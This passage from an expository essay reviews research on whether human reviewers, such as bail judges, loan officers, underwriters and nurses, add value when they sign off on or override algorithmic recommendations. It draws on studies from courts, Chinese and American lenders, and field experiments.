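The bank can then compare lenient and strict reviewers. Suppose a strict underwriter approves 80 of every 100 applicants and 3.2 of those 80 default, while a lenient one approves 90 and 4.5 default. The lenient underwriter makes ten more loans and has 1.3 more defaults, so the default rate among applicants whom only she would approve is about 13%. The bank has learned something about people its strict underwriter would refuse, and it didn't need a special experiment. But the calculation assumes that the lenient underwriter approves everyone the strict one would,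 plus ten more. If they disagree about who is risky, the 13% doesn't describe any real group of applicants.

An organisation can also plant test cases with known answers in a reviewer's ordinary work and attach a deliberately wrong recommendation to some of them. This measures *h* and *f* directly. A reviewer who catches 8 of 20 planted errors has an estimated *h* of 40%, although with so few cases the true figure could plausibly lie between about 19% and 64%. Planted cases work better in lending than in live triage, where a fictitious patient can't appear in person and a false recommendation for a real one would be dangerous. Hospitals would have to use past records, which removes the time pressure that makes triage hard.

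### Sixty-two bail judges

The most thorough attempt to handle selective outcomes comes from American criminal courts. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied pretrial release decisions by judges in a large mid-Atlantic city, where an algorithm scores each defendant and recommends release or detention. The data have the same gap as lending data, because they show whether a defendant misses a court date or is arrested again only if the judge releases him.

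The study covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain. The overall rate was 18%, close to the rate for release, because the algorithm seldom recommended detention. A reader might suspect deference from the 12% alone, or conclude from the 54% alone that the judges ignored the tool.

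Angelova and her co-authors wanted to know whether these overrides made the decisions more accurate. They first had to deal with strictness. A judge may agree completely with the algorithm about who is riskier and still detain more people than its designers intended. Her overrides then reflect a preference about how many people to release, and they reveal nothing about her skill. So the economists compared each judge with the algorithm at *her own* release rate. If she released 85% of defendants, they asked what would have happened had the algorithm released the 85% with the lowest scores. For each judge they calculated:

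difference = misconduct rate among the people she released − misconduct rate among the people the algorithm would have released

A positive difference means that her overrides made outcomes worse. The second term is hard to measure because the algorithm would have released some people whom the judges detained, so their outcomes on release are missing. The method fills this gap in three steps.

1. *Estimate the misconduct rate of everyone below a given score.* Judges rotate through shifts, so it is close to chance which judge a defendant gets within a particular shift and period. For all defendants below the score, each judge supplies one point on a graph: the share she released, and the share of those who went on to misbehave. Many judges released nearly everyone in the low-risk groups. The economists fitted a line through the 62 points and extended it to a release rate of 100%, where there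 is no selection left. This gave a misconduct rate of 14.7% for all defendants and 13.8% for those the algorithm would have released.
2. *Repeat this at other scores.* The results trace out how the algorithm would have performed at any release rate from just under 70% to 100%, which provides a comparison for every judge.
3. *Count the judges above and below the algorithm's line.* A judge with few cases can land on the wrong side by luck, so this step includes a correction for statistical noise.

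About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and on average their discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points. The people they released had a misconduct rate of 15.9%, higher than the 14.7% estimated for all defendants, so releasing everyone would have resulted in a lower rate. An estimated 69% of the judges did worse than a judge who released people at random. The standard error of that estimate is 14 points, so the true share could be anywhere from about 40% to nearly 100%.

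The other 10% beat the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues did, at similar scores and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. This is probably the study's most important result for measuring sign-off, because it means a court administrator could not have identified the better judges from their override rates. Experience, gender and party would not have helped either. The only characteristic with a statistically significant link to skill was a background in law enforcement, and judges with that background were less likely to be among the better ones.

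A judge's performance in the first half of her cases predicted her performance in the second half fairly well, so the differences between judges were not just luck. But even with an average of about 600 cases per judge, the estimates were generally too noisy to show reliably how good any one judge was. A bank that wants to grade individual underwriters will often have the same problem.

The method depends on extending a line to a release rate that most judges don't reach. When the economists extended it only as far as the most lenient judge and made best- and worst-case assumptions about the remaining defendants, they still found that at least 87% of judges did worse than the algorithm. Without random assignment, such assumptions about the detained defendants would have put the share of underperforming judges anywhere from 0% to 98%.

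The method also depends on knowing what the judges were trying to do. A judge might accept more missed court dates to prevent violence, and a general misconduct rate would then make her look worse than she is. The results barely changed when Angelova and colleagues counted only violent offences or weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society. The law in this city also gives bail judges a single aim, to release most people while minimising misconduct. A lender cares about profit, which depends on interest as well as defaults, and a triage nurse has to balance one patient's wait against everyone else's. Applying the method to either would require a carefully chosen outcome measure.

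The 90% figure is not a reliable estimate for banks or hospitals. It comes from one city, where the judges generally decided from a written report before hearings that lasted less than five minutes, whereas an underwriter can telephone the applicant. The better judges may succeed because they make better use of information the algorithm lacks, but *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, calls the evidence for this suggestive and notes the small number of judges.

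Compliance can change substantially for reasons unrelated to the cases. A follow-up, *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024), found that just before an election, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain. Their compliance returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed. An auditor looking only at the pre-election months would have seen fewer overrides of that advice and might have concluded that the judges had come to trust the algorithm.

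### Why a reviewer may never find out

An economist with thousands of cases can estimate whether a reviewer improves on a machine, but the reviewer has only her own experience. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) shows mathematically that this experience may never be enough for her to tell.

*Is Your Machine Better Than You?* models a doctor who decides, for one patient after another, whether to perform a biopsy. She forms her own opinion and sees the machine's recommendation, but she doesn't know which of them is more accurate. Each time, she does what seems best for the patient, given how far she currently trusts the machine. If she performs the biopsy, she learns from the result whether the machine was right and adjusts her trust. If she doesn't, she learns nothing. The paper calls this verification bias.

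Suppose a doctor has come to rely on a machine whose judgement is better than hers, and she performs biopsies only on the patients it flags. Her trust rises with every confirmed disease and falls with every needless biopsy, but she gets no confirmation when the machine correctly clears a healthy patient. If the disease is rare, the needless biopsies reduce her trust so much that she eventually goes back to her own judgement. She then performs biopsies on patients she suspects have the disease, including some the machine had cleared. Those results let her assess the machine more fairly, and her trust recovers. The cycle then repeats, so she never permanently ignores the machine or stops overruling it.

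The proofs by de Véricourt and Gurkan show when this happens. While the doctor follows the machine, her trust drifts on average by

*p* × *a* × log(*a* / *a*′) + (1 − *p*) × *c* × log(*c* / *c*′)

where *p* is the share of patients who need a biopsy, *a* is the share of those whom a good machine flags, and *c* is the share of the other patients whom it flags by mistake. The same letters with a dash stand for a poor machine. The part before the plus sign is positive, because a good machine catches more disease. The part after it is negative, because a good machine raises fewer false alarms, so each false alarm is evidence that the machine is poor. When *p* is small, the negative part wins.

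Suppose, using invented numbers, that a good machine flags 90% of the patients who need a biopsy and 10% of the others, while a poor one flags 70% and 20%. If fewer than about 23% of patients need a biopsy, a doctor with the good machine will waver forever. If more than about 44% do, a doctor with the poor machine may become permanently convinced that it is better than she is. Between 23% and 44%, she eventually learns the truth about either machine.

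In ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans, but how do we know* (2023), de Véricourt says that people may wrongly overrule machines not only because they mistrust them, but also because they don't get the feedback they would need to learn. This lack of feedback is another possible explanation for behaviour that looks like algorithm aversion.

Lending could well produce the opposite mistake. An underwriter finds out whether an applicant will repay only by making the loan, and most applicants repay, so *p* is high. If the model applies, an underwriter is more likely to settle permanently on a poor scoring system than to doubt a good one forever. This extrapolates from a mathematical model to people, who don't revise their beliefs as neatly as the model's doctor does. Still, it suggests that telling reviewers to "learn from experience" won't work unless somebody also shows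 them the results of cases where they took no action.

### Time, records, reasons and order

Since the override rate can't establish whether a review took place, auditors look for other traces of it.

Time per case is the easiest measure to collect. If the recorded time is too short for a person to have read the relevant material, that is strong evidence that nobody properly reviewed the case. Doctors at the American health insurer Cigna, for example, reportedly spent seconds on each claim. A long time is much weaker evidence that a review took place, because a file can stay open while the underwriter does something else.

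Average review times are also misleading. One reviewer might spend 5 seconds on each of 95 obvious cases and 20 minutes on each of 5 difficult ones, which averages about 65 seconds. Another might spend 65 seconds on every case. Only the first reviewer seems to be responding to the cases. A more useful measure is whether reviewers slow down when the file contains something that conflicts with the recommendation.

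Logs of which records a reviewer opened can show whether she looked at anything the model had not used. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average, but contextual information did. But opening more records doesn't guarantee better decisions. The weaker bail judges also had information that the algorithm lacked, and they gave too much weight to details such as an out-of-state address, which only weakly predicts misconduct.

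Written reasons can show how a reviewer used the information. In a survey by Angelova and colleagues, the weaker judges said they gave far more importance to demographic factors such as race when setting money bail, while the better ones emphasised mental health, drug use and financial resources. Reasons recorded for each case might reveal a similar difference among underwriters. They are much less useful if everyone picks the top item from a software menu, or if staff must justify overrides but not agreements, because a reviewer who always agrees then records no reasons.

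It matters whether reviewers see a recommendation before judging a case themselves, because it can change their decision without leaving any sign of disagreement. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases and not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. An override log would record those extra lenient decisions as agreement. The results fit the idea that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge, perhaps because the judge can point to it if a release goes badly.

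If reviewers have to record their own decision before they see the recommendation, an auditor can count how often the advice changed their minds. Researchers can also measure its influence by withholding it at random. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) uses data from the first randomised trial of giving judges a pretrial risk score, and develops statistical methods for comparing decisions made with and without it. Without such a comparison, 90% agreement might mean that reviewers deferred to the system, or that they would have reached the same decisions anyway.

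### What bank supervisors want in the log

American bank supervisors have long expected lenders to track overrides. In a bulletin on credit scoring, the OCC (1997) said bank management must review tracking reports, including reports on how overridden loans perform. The FDIC tells its examiners to check the number and types of overrides, verify that management reads the override reports and tracks performance adequately, and determine whether overrides have affected the quality of the bank's loans. A bank can't meet these expectations unless it logs each override and links it to the borrower's later repayments.

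The logs mainly help protect the bank from losses. The bank can use them to check whether loans approved through low-side overrides default too often, but not whether refusals made through high-side overrides were justified. Supervisors also have reason to check refusals for discrimination, and the OCC's fair-lending handbook includes an appendix on scoring systems and overrides.

A logged override may also have involved no individual judgement. The FDIC describes high-side overrides in which staff decline an applicant because of rules or other guidelines that management has set. If the rule is to refuse anyone with a recent bankruptcy, the log will show an override when an employee refuses such an applicant despite a passing score, even though she had no discretion. To use the log as evidence of review, an auditor would have to separate overrides that policy required from those an underwriter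 decided on after reading the file.

### Why hospital "overrides" are harder to count

The term "override" is even less precise on hospital wards, where software may record one whenever someone closes a deterioration alert without taking the suggested action.

A log may record three identical overrides when three nurses close the same alert for different reasons. The first is tired of alerts and closes it unread. The second is giving a drug, closes the window so that she can finish, and calls the doctor ten minutes later. The third examined the patient shortly before and knows that his pulse is high because he has just walked back from the bathroom. Only the third nurse made a considered decision to disagree, while the second followed the advice a little late.

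Repeated alerts distort the count further. Suppose 20 patients set off 100 alerts in a week. Staff visit 15 of the patients, each in response to one alert, and close the other 85 alerts. The override rate per alert is 85%, but only 5 of the 20 patients, or 25%, went without a visit. Once a nurse has seen a patient and decided that he is stable, closing the next four alerts about him may be reasonable, but it adds four overrides to the total for a single judgement.

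To tell these apart, a hospital would have to link each closed alert to whether, and how soon, anyone then visited the patient, took new measurements or called for help. It would also need the person who closed the alert to give a reason, preferably after the urgent work was done, since a nurse who has to choose from a list before returning to a patient will probably choose whatever closes the window fastest.

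## What lenders' records show about human decisions over automated ones

A lender's records can link the software's recommendation to the final decision and to what the borrower later repaid. They are therefore more useful than an override rate for judging whether staff improve on the software's recommendations, but researchers still have to estimate what would have happened if the lender had followed the software.

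### A Chinese lender that brought its loan officers back

The most detailed evidence comes from a company in Zhejiang province that lends to small businesses. Loan officers decided every case until 2020. An AI model then decided alone until mid-2023, when the company hired experienced officers from other institutions to make the final decisions. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives two main reasons for returning to human decisions. Regulators had capped the company's interest rate at 24%, so the model had less room to offset a high risk by charging more. Competition was also pushing the company towards new borrowers for whom soft information probably mattered more.

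A customer officer first helps the applicant with the form. The AI system adds more than 20,000 variables from credit records, data vendors and other sources. It then recommends approval or refusal and, in either case, suggests an amount, an interest rate and a term. The company assigns the case at random to a loan officer, who meets the applicant and the customer officer online for about 30 minutes, makes the final decision and writes down the reasons.

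The study covers 18,490 loans that about two dozen officers approved in 2024. The AI had recommended refusing 60.9% of them, so the officers' sign-off was not a formality. Because all of these loans were approved, the figure doesn't show what share of the AI's refusals officers overruled. The officers also changed the terms, offering on average 161,846 yuan at 14.5% interest for 25 months, where the AI had suggested 126,947 yuan at 18.2% for 17 months.

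### Estimating a profit that nobody earned

The company's actual profit on a loan is the present value of the borrower's payments minus the amount lent. To estimate the profit under the AI's terms, Chen and colleagues adjust the borrower's actual repayment record to fit those terms. If the AI recommended half the officer's credit limit, they assume the borrower would have drawn half as much and repaid half as much principal on each date, with interest at the AI's rate.

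In one example, the AI recommended lending up to 100,000 yuan at 15.8%, and the officer approved up to 200,000 at 13.8%. The borrower drew 100,000 and the company made 5,933 yuan. Under the AI's terms, the borrower would have drawn 50,000, for an estimated profit of 3,491. The difference of 2,442 yuan, or 2.44% of the amount lent, counts as the officer's contribution.

This officer did better only by lending more. The AI's smaller loan would have earned about 7% of the amount lent, against 6% for the officer's. More generally, the measure works out as

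officer's effect = *p* − *r* × *q*

where *p* is the profit per yuan lent on the officer's terms, *q* is the estimated profit per yuan on the AI's terms, and *r* is the AI's recommended amount divided by the officer's. When an officer lends much more than the AI advised, *r* is small, so the officer usually looks good if the borrower repays and bad if the borrower defaults. Differences in loan size accordingly account for most of what the researchers can explain about the officers' effect.

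By this measure, officers added an average of 0.209% of the amount lent. The effect was positive for 57% of loans, according to slides that Chen and colleagues presented in May 2026. The effect varied widely, with a standard deviation of 6.2 percentage points.

The average also depends on the interest rate assumed for loans the AI wanted to refuse. The December 2025 version of the paper used the AI's own suggested rate and reported an average of −0.495%, with 52% of loans positive. The April 2026 version uses the average rate on loans approved in the previous month, which is generally lower. This reduced the AI's estimated average profit from 13,377 yuan to 12,109, while the officers' actual average stayed at 13,153. Changing this one assumption about hypothetical loans turned a loss into a gain, so the study doesn't settle whether the officers improved decisions on average.

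It also can't establish whether the company should have refused the 61%, who would have received nothing if the company had followed the AI. The April version assumes that the company would have lent the money at the average rate instead, but it still uses the AI's suggested amount and the original borrower's repayment record. In effect, it compares two sets of loan terms rather than a loan with a refusal. Once the researchers account for loan size, rate and term, overriding a refusal has almost no separate association with the officers' effect.

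In a discussion of *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Liu objects most strongly to the assumption that the same borrowers would have defaulted under the AI's terms. Suppose an officer doubles a loan and the larger repayments push the borrower into default. The method counts the AI's smaller loan as a default too, which hides part of the officer's mistake. Liu proposes estimating how the chance of default changes with the terms, or controlling for the AI's own risk score. Chen and colleagues found broadly similar patterns when they repeated their analysis on the 84% of loans that never fell ten days behind, but this check leaves out the loans Liu is worried about.

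### What helped and what hurt

Comparing kinds of loan is more informative than looking at the average. To find soft information, the researchers used the notes officers wrote when they approved a loan. In one, an officer recorded that a borrower's debts had risen because of a home renovation that was now complete. Assistants classified 2,000 notes by hand, and a language model trained on those notes then classified the rest.

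The table shows how much the officers' effect differs between loans with and without a feature, in percentage points of the amount lent. A value of +0.46 means the effect is 460 yuan higher on a 100,000-yuan loan with the feature than on one without it.

| Feature | Share of loans | All of 2024 | Jan–June | July–Dec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note mentions family support | 12.7% | +0.46 | +0.20 | +0.79 |
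| Note explains a lawsuit or unusual cash flow | 15.0% | +0.44 | +0.40 | +0.48 |
| Long note | 25.3% | +0.37 | +0.26 | +0.48 |
| Client or acquaintance referred the borrower | 34.3% | +0.22 | +0.27 | +0.15 |
| Note discusses business prospects | 14.1% | +0.22 | +0.02 | +0.47 |
| Officer and borrower come from the same province | 5.0% | −1.00 | −1.57 | −0.31 |
| Customer officer works in a remote area | 12.6% | −0.60 | −0.88 | −0.20 |
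| Officer is behind on approvals that day | 41.1% | −0.70 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Borrower has loans elsewhere | 38.3% | −1.47 | −1.32 | −1.72 |
| Officer requests papers the AI has already processed | 17.6% | −0.48 | −0.35 | −0.74 |
| Approval falls in a peak hour | 25.6% | −0.23 | 0.00 | −0.60 |
| Approval falls near a public holiday | 5.0% | −0.39 | −0.22 | −0.85 |

All the full-year differences are statistically significant, though several of the half-year ones are not. The differences are small compared with the spread in results, so none would help much in predicting how a particular loan turns out.

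The company encouraged the pressure that made approval targets harmful by putting a large screen in the meeting room that showed officers' progress in real time. In the study, an officer counts as behind if she had approved fewer loans so far that day than the median officer over the same hours in the previous week. Officers were behind for two loans in five. An officer who is behind has the authority to refuse and half an hour to ask questions, but she also has a reason to approve the loan that has nothing to do with the applicant.

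Chen and colleagues attribute the largest negative figure, for borrowers with loans elsewhere, to algorithm aversion. They argue that the AI performs best in complicated cases, so officers who adjust its terms as freely as usual do more damage there. In their slides, they illustrate this attitude with the remark that "with more than ten years of experience, we have better judgement than the model."

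Caution would explain at least part of this result. With the other features held constant, the figure is about the same among loans that never defaulted (−1.46) as in the whole sample. Officers can't have lost money on those loans through defaults, but they could have scored badly by lending less than usual relative to the AI's advice, or at a lower rate. When the researchers remove most of the influence of loan size, the figure shrinks to −0.57. Lending less to people who already owe money elsewhere may have reduced the company's profit on these loans, but it isn't obviously an aversion to algorithms.

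### When pay began to depend on defaults

Before July 2024 the company had no formal rule for evaluating its officers, and loan quality did not explicitly count. On 1 July it began giving equal weight to the number of loans an officer approved and the default rate on loans approved in the previous 12 months.

Shared origins and remote customer officers then did much less harm, and notes about family support were associated with larger gains. These changes are consistent with officers using their discretion more carefully. But results suffered more than before when officers were behind on approvals or borrowers had other loans. Peak hours, which had made no difference before, were now associated with worse results. The researchers suggest that officers relied less on the AI and tired more easily once defaults affected their pay.

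The only evidence that the pay rule had an effect is a before-and-after comparison at one company, which also separated the department that approves loans from the one that finds borrowers around the same time. The researchers also had to drop loans that had not yet matured, which probably removed more of the long-term loans made later. An officer who worries about defaults may also lend smaller amounts, which counts as lost profit under this measure whenever the borrower repays.

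### The refusals that are missing

All of these results come from loans that officers approved. The study therefore leaves out high-side overrides, in which an officer rejects an applicant whom the AI would have accepted. It doesn't count the losses avoided when that applicant is fraudulent or the interest lost when the applicant is sound.

The researchers argue that cases that the officer and the AI both refuse would not change their conclusions. Liu accepts this for the average effect but not for the comparisons in the table. Officers may approve a doubtful applicant only when they hear something reassuring, such as a son's promise to help with repayments. Applicants whose families sounded less convincing would then be missing from the sample, so family support would look more valuable than it is. The bias probably has the opposite effect for personal ties and targets, so their true harm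 could be larger than it looks.

Liu suggests that the company count the applicants whom the AI approved but officers refused. He thinks the concern would be small if they made up less than 5%, but that the comparisons would need much stronger caveats at 20 to 30%.

Loan officers don't always change automated decisions this much. In *Does FinTech reduce human biases?*, Chen, Dong and colleagues found that officers made only modest adjustments when an algorithm supplied the lending decision, and that disparities between local and nonlocal borrowers shrank. Credit scores offered only as advice had no discernible effect on bias. The Zhejiang system also supplies a full decision, but its officers changed it heavily, so the form of the recommendation can't be the only factor. The company had hired people specifically to add what its model lacked.

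### American mortgages: lenders stricter than their software

Data on American mortgages include applications that lenders refused. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, studied nearly 9 million applications from 2018 and 2019. Each had gone through underwriting software from Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, the government-controlled companies that buy mortgages from lenders, or from the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which insures them. The software checks the applicant's risk and the loan's eligibility, then makes a recommendation that the lender does not have to follow. A loan officer helps the borrower with the application, but an underwriter in a separate department makes the final decision.

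Lenders refused applicants of every racial group more often than the software recommended, but not necessarily because underwriters judged the same facts differently. Some refusals may follow from new information about the application, as when an underwriter can't verify an applicant's income or an appraiser values the house at less than the purchase price. Others may follow from the lender's own stricter rules, known as overlays, such as a higher minimum credit score. In those cases the underwriter may only be applying the lender's rules in place of the software's. Underwriters can also be more lenient than the software, for example when they accept a good explanation for a problem in someone's credit history.

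Bhutta and his co-authors mainly wanted to find out whether lenders used this freedom to discriminate. Lenders refused 18% of Black applicants and 8% of white ones. The software is not allowed to use race or neighbourhood, but it would still have produced a gap of about 9 percentage points, because Black applicants had lower credit scores and more debt on average. Among applicants with the same recommendation, the gap in lenders' decisions was 4.3 points. After also accounting for credit scores, debts, income and other recorded factors, the gap was 2 points for Black applicants and between 1 and 1.4 points for Hispanic and Asian ones.

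Some of the remainder probably reflects risks missing from the data, such as low cash reserves. The researchers measured how strict each of the 100 largest lenders was with white applicants and compared this with its unexplained refusals of minority applicants. The strictest lenders had the largest gaps, while the least strict had gaps close to zero. Stricter lenders also had fewer borrowers in serious arrears, even among loans with similar recorded risks. Uniform overlays therefore probably account for part of the gap. The overlays may still be unfair, since the government bears most of the credit risk on these loans and the lender's extra caution may not be justified.

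Bhutta and colleagues kept the estimate of 1 to 2 points in the version they published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2025. Because of overlays, a researcher who saw only the recommendation and the final decision could easily mistake a lender's strictness for careful review.

### The last week of the month

Giacoletti, Heimer and Yu (2026), in *Temporal Focal Points and Economic Outcomes*, found that the unexplained gap in approval rates between Black and white applicants depends on the time of the month. It should not if it came only from applicants' circumstances. In mortgage data from 2018 to 2022, Black applicants' approval rate was 2.4 percentage points lower than that of comparable white applicants in the first week of the month, and about the same by the last week. The comparison controls for the software's recommendation, credit scores and debts, among other things.

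Applications arrive steadily throughout the month, but about half of all loans close in the final week. Loan officers commonly earn commission on volume and must meet monthly minimums, which a sample contract in the paper sets at three loans or $600,000. The gap narrowed by 3 to 3.3 points for officers who ranked in the bottom half of their firm the previous month, and by a similar amount at firms that tend to lose their weakest performers.

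These officers can't approve loans themselves, but they can choose which applicants to help with a missing document or an error in a credit report. Black borrowers report more of these problems. The most likely explanation is that a deadline makes officers do work they would otherwise leave undone, so more of these applications reach closing. An earlier version of the paper, *Using High-Frequency Evaluations to Estimate Discrimination*, argued instead that quotas leave officers less room for subjective assessments at the end of the month.

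Timing could produce a similar pattern without changing anybody's decision, because the data record when a loan closed, not when the underwriter approved it. Suppose a lender receives 100 applications each from white and Black applicants, and for each group approves 80 and refuses 20, with five refusals in each of four weeks. If 15 white applicants close in each of the first three weeks and 35 in the last, their measured approval rate is 75% (15 out of 20) in week one and 88% in week four. If Black applicants' paperwork takes longer, so that 10 close in each of the first three weeks and 50 in the last, their measured rate rises from 67% to 91%. The gap in week one disappears by week four even though the lender treated the two groups identically.

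Giacoletti and colleagues discuss the missing approval dates and test whether borrowers delay closing to save on interest. Black applicants did not respond more strongly to that incentive than other applicants, and the researchers estimate that borrowers' preferences explain less than half of the change. The tests are less convincing at ruling out delays caused by paperwork, particularly since Black applicants are more likely to be an officer's last loan of the month. In older data, loans made to Black borrowers in the last week of the month tended to perform relatively well, so there is no sign that officers were pushing through bad loans to meet their quotas.

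Pressure to approve seems to have had opposite effects in the two countries. In Zhejiang it reduced the value of the officers' decisions, while in the United States it may have helped creditworthy applicants whose files needed more work. One reason could be that the Chinese officer can approve the loan herself, whereas the American one has to assemble a file that an underwriter will accept.

### What an FHA signature certifies

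The FHA makes an unusually clear distinction between signing for the data and signing for the decision. Its scoring program, the TOTAL Mortgage Scorecard, rates an application "accept" or "refer". A "refer" means that an underwriter has to assess the application manually, not that it has been refused.

The lender's approval form, HUD-92900-A, has long had a different certification for each result. For an accepted loan, a lender's representative certifies the integrity of the data entered in the scorecard and that a qualified underwriter reviewed the appraisal of the house. The representative doesn't claim to have weighed the borrower's credit. For a referred loan, the underwriter signs, certifying that she personally reviewed the appraisal, the credit application and the associated documents, and that she used due diligence.

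Even after the scorecard accepts a loan, the FHA's handbook sometimes requires the lender to downgrade it to manual underwriting, for example when the applicant disputes $1,000 or more in accounts with a bad payment record. Someone therefore has to check accepted loans for facts that the scorecard may have handled badly.

By the definitions used here, the signature on an accepted loan is close to nominal as a credit decision, but it helps guard against false income data, which would make the score worthless. It is also less misleading than most nominal sign-offs, since the form doesn't suggest that anyone reassessed the borrower. The underwriter's signature on a referred loan is meant to show that she did a substantive review, but the form can't prove that she did.

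### Loans that nobody signs

Some lenders have largely stopped requiring individual sign-off. Upstart, an American company whose models assess borrowers for banks and other lenders, reported in its Securities and Exchange Commission filings for 2024 and 2025 that about nine in ten loans were fully automated. For a personal loan, this means the company required no human involvement from the first request for a rate until the money was paid out.

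People at Upstart's partner lenders still make decisions, but mostly about groups of borrowers, such as how much risk to accept. In the remaining tenth of loans, a person may only have checked an applicant's identity or income, so not all of these loans necessarily involved a human credit decision.

The figure is also a share of completed loans, so it doesn't show whether anyone reviewed the refusals.

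## Field experiments that gave loan officers more or less say

When a lender changes the role of its staff, a before-and-after comparison can't rule out that something else changed at the same time. Randomly assigning how much say people get gives clearer evidence. At least four such experiments have taken place at working lenders, and their results look contradictory at first. Software did better than human underwriters at an American car lender, but suppliers who could adjust a machine-made credit limit did better than suppliers who mostly had to accept it.

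### Car loans decided by a person or by software

In 2013 one of the ten largest American car lenders introduced a system that could decide on applications without an underwriter. It kept its underwriters and randomly assigned each application, with equal odds, to a person or the system. The lender gets its loans through more than 4,000 dealerships and competes with other lenders for them. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025), in *Rise of the Machines*, studied about 2 million applications, which led to 140,000 loans.

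The system's loans earned 10.2% more profit than the underwriters' loans and had a 6.8% lower default rate, both in relative terms. In slides from 2021, Jansen and colleagues put the profit on the underwriters' loans at 26.4% and the system's advantage at 2.7 percentage points. The system's default rate was 1.6 points lower, which implies that roughly 24% of the underwriters' loans defaulted, so many of these borrowers were risky. The system also charged 0.44 percentage points more interest, which explains some of the extra profit. But higher rates don't normally make people more likely to repay, so the system probably chose its borrowers better too.

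The gap was widest among the riskiest applicants. In the quarter of loans with the lowest credit scores, the system earned 4.1 points more than the underwriters, compared with 1.9 points in the quarter with the highest. The system's advantage also grew with a loan's complexity, which the researchers measured as the size of the error to expect when predicting whether it would default. This counts against the common idea that software should handle the easy cases and people the hard ones.

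Some of the underwriters' poor results came more from incentives than from difficulty. When a high-risk borrower's loan exceeded 125% of the car's value, the lender required an exception and a higher interest rate. An underwriter could win such a borrower with a better price by keeping the loan just under that limit. The people who got loans from underwriters just under the limit had lower credit scores and more debt, and the underwriters gave them an extra discount of about 0.27 percentage points relative to the system. The profit gap widened to 7.5 points on loans just under the limit. After three years, the system's loans in that range had a default rate 8 points lower than the underwriters'.

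These underwriters had real authority and used it, but partly for reasons that had nothing to do with whether the borrower could repay.

The headline figure is profit per loan, not total profit. Suppose people and software each receive 1,000 applications for loans of equal size. If people make 80 loans at 26.4% profit and the software makes 70 at 29.1%, the software earns more per loan but about 4% less overall. A lender deciding whether to automate would also want to know the profit per application.

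The underwriters' discretion was also fairly limited. They worked from written guidelines, which Jansen and colleagues reproduce in their online appendix, so the study didn't compare software with unrestricted human judgment. It also had no group in which an underwriter reviewed the system's decision, which makes it strong evidence about replacing people but only indirect evidence about sign-off.

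Software may also lose some of its advantage when the economy changes abruptly. Khoei argues that models trained on old data become less accurate after a large shock, while underwriters can adapt immediately, and tests this in the American car loan market. The argument is plausible, but the test compares lenders without random assignment.

### A slider for the credit limit

Trade credit is the time a supplier gives a business customer to pay for goods. It works like a short, interest-free loan, and the supplier mainly has to decide how much each customer may owe. Credit2B, a company that pools payment data from suppliers, uses a neural network to score customers from 0 to 100 on how likely they are to pay on time, and then recommends a credit limit.

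Many suppliers used Credit2B's report to document their approvals. Some had to follow the recommended credit limit, while others could depart from it a little or with a senior manager's consent. In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) worked with Credit2B to loosen this constraint. They gave about half of 428 suppliers, chosen at random, a slider that started at the recommended limit and could move up or down. Moving it changed the limit in the report itself, so the paperwork would match the supplier's decision. Neither group knew it was in an experiment.

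The slider mostly gave suppliers more authority to use what they already knew about their customers, without giving them new information. This makes the experiment a rare test of one of the conditions for substantive sign-off.

Suppliers used the slider. Before the experiment, the amount they lent differed from the recommended limit by about 51% on average, so even the control group had some discretion. The difference then grew by about 18 percentage points more in the slider group than in the control group. Total lending didn't change noticeably. Suppliers with the slider made many small cuts and fewer, larger increases, and they moved money from the safest customers towards customers with lower scores.

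Over the next two months, late payment nevertheless fell by 13% more in the slider group than in the control group. The researchers call this default, but it means a sum went from not yet due to up to 30 days overdue, which is much milder than default on a car loan. The slider group also sent fewer debts to collection agencies. Its customers' average credit score from Experian, a separate credit bureau, rose by 2.8 points more on a 100-point scale.

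Almost all of the improvement came from privately held customers with no account on Facebook, Twitter or LinkedIn. Extra discretion made no detectable difference for customers who had one. Costello and colleagues suggest that models can now use such public information, so people have an advantage only with customers who have almost no online presence. Consistent with this explanation, suppliers had recorded personal comments on 18% of the customers whose limits they changed most and on 6% of the others.

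Late payment got worse among customers who had many suppliers. The slider group's orders rose by a reported 68% more than the control group's, so some suppliers may have accepted slower payment to win business, but the margin of error on that figure reaches almost to zero. These subgroup results are also hard to reconcile with the overall result, because late payment clearly fell for all customers together, yet it rose for those with many suppliers and barely fell for the rest. Both subgroup estimates are imprecise, and it would be unwise to base a lending policy on them.

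The study has other weaknesses. Credit2B didn't save the slider's movements, so the researchers had to infer its use from the amounts lent. They hadn't registered the subgroups in advance, which makes a chance finding more likely. A later machine-learning search picked out similar customers, but it was based on where suppliers departed from the model, not on who paid on time. Costello sits on Credit2B's advisory board, as the paper discloses. Two months is also a short time to judge a credit decision, even for loans that fall due quickly.

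### Showing reviewers more, and showing them why

Letting reviewers disagree with the software does little good if they can't tell when it is wrong. Two experiments in microlending, or making very small loans, tested what might help reviewers spot its errors.

In *1 + 1 > 2?*, Lu and Zhang (2025) report a two-stage experiment with a large Asian microloan company. They varied how much information the company's evaluators had, whether they worked with the software, and whether they saw an explanation of its output. Neither extra information alone nor explanations alone helped evaluators improve on the software. When evaluators had both, the default rate was significantly lower than with the software alone.

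A lower default rate doesn't prove better judgment, since an evaluator can achieve it by refusing more people. But Lu and Zhang also found that predictions became more accurate and gender gaps shrank. In their account, having both an explanation and a full file prompted evaluators to think again. The explanation drew attention to certain features of an applicant, which evaluators could then connect to details they had overlooked in the file.

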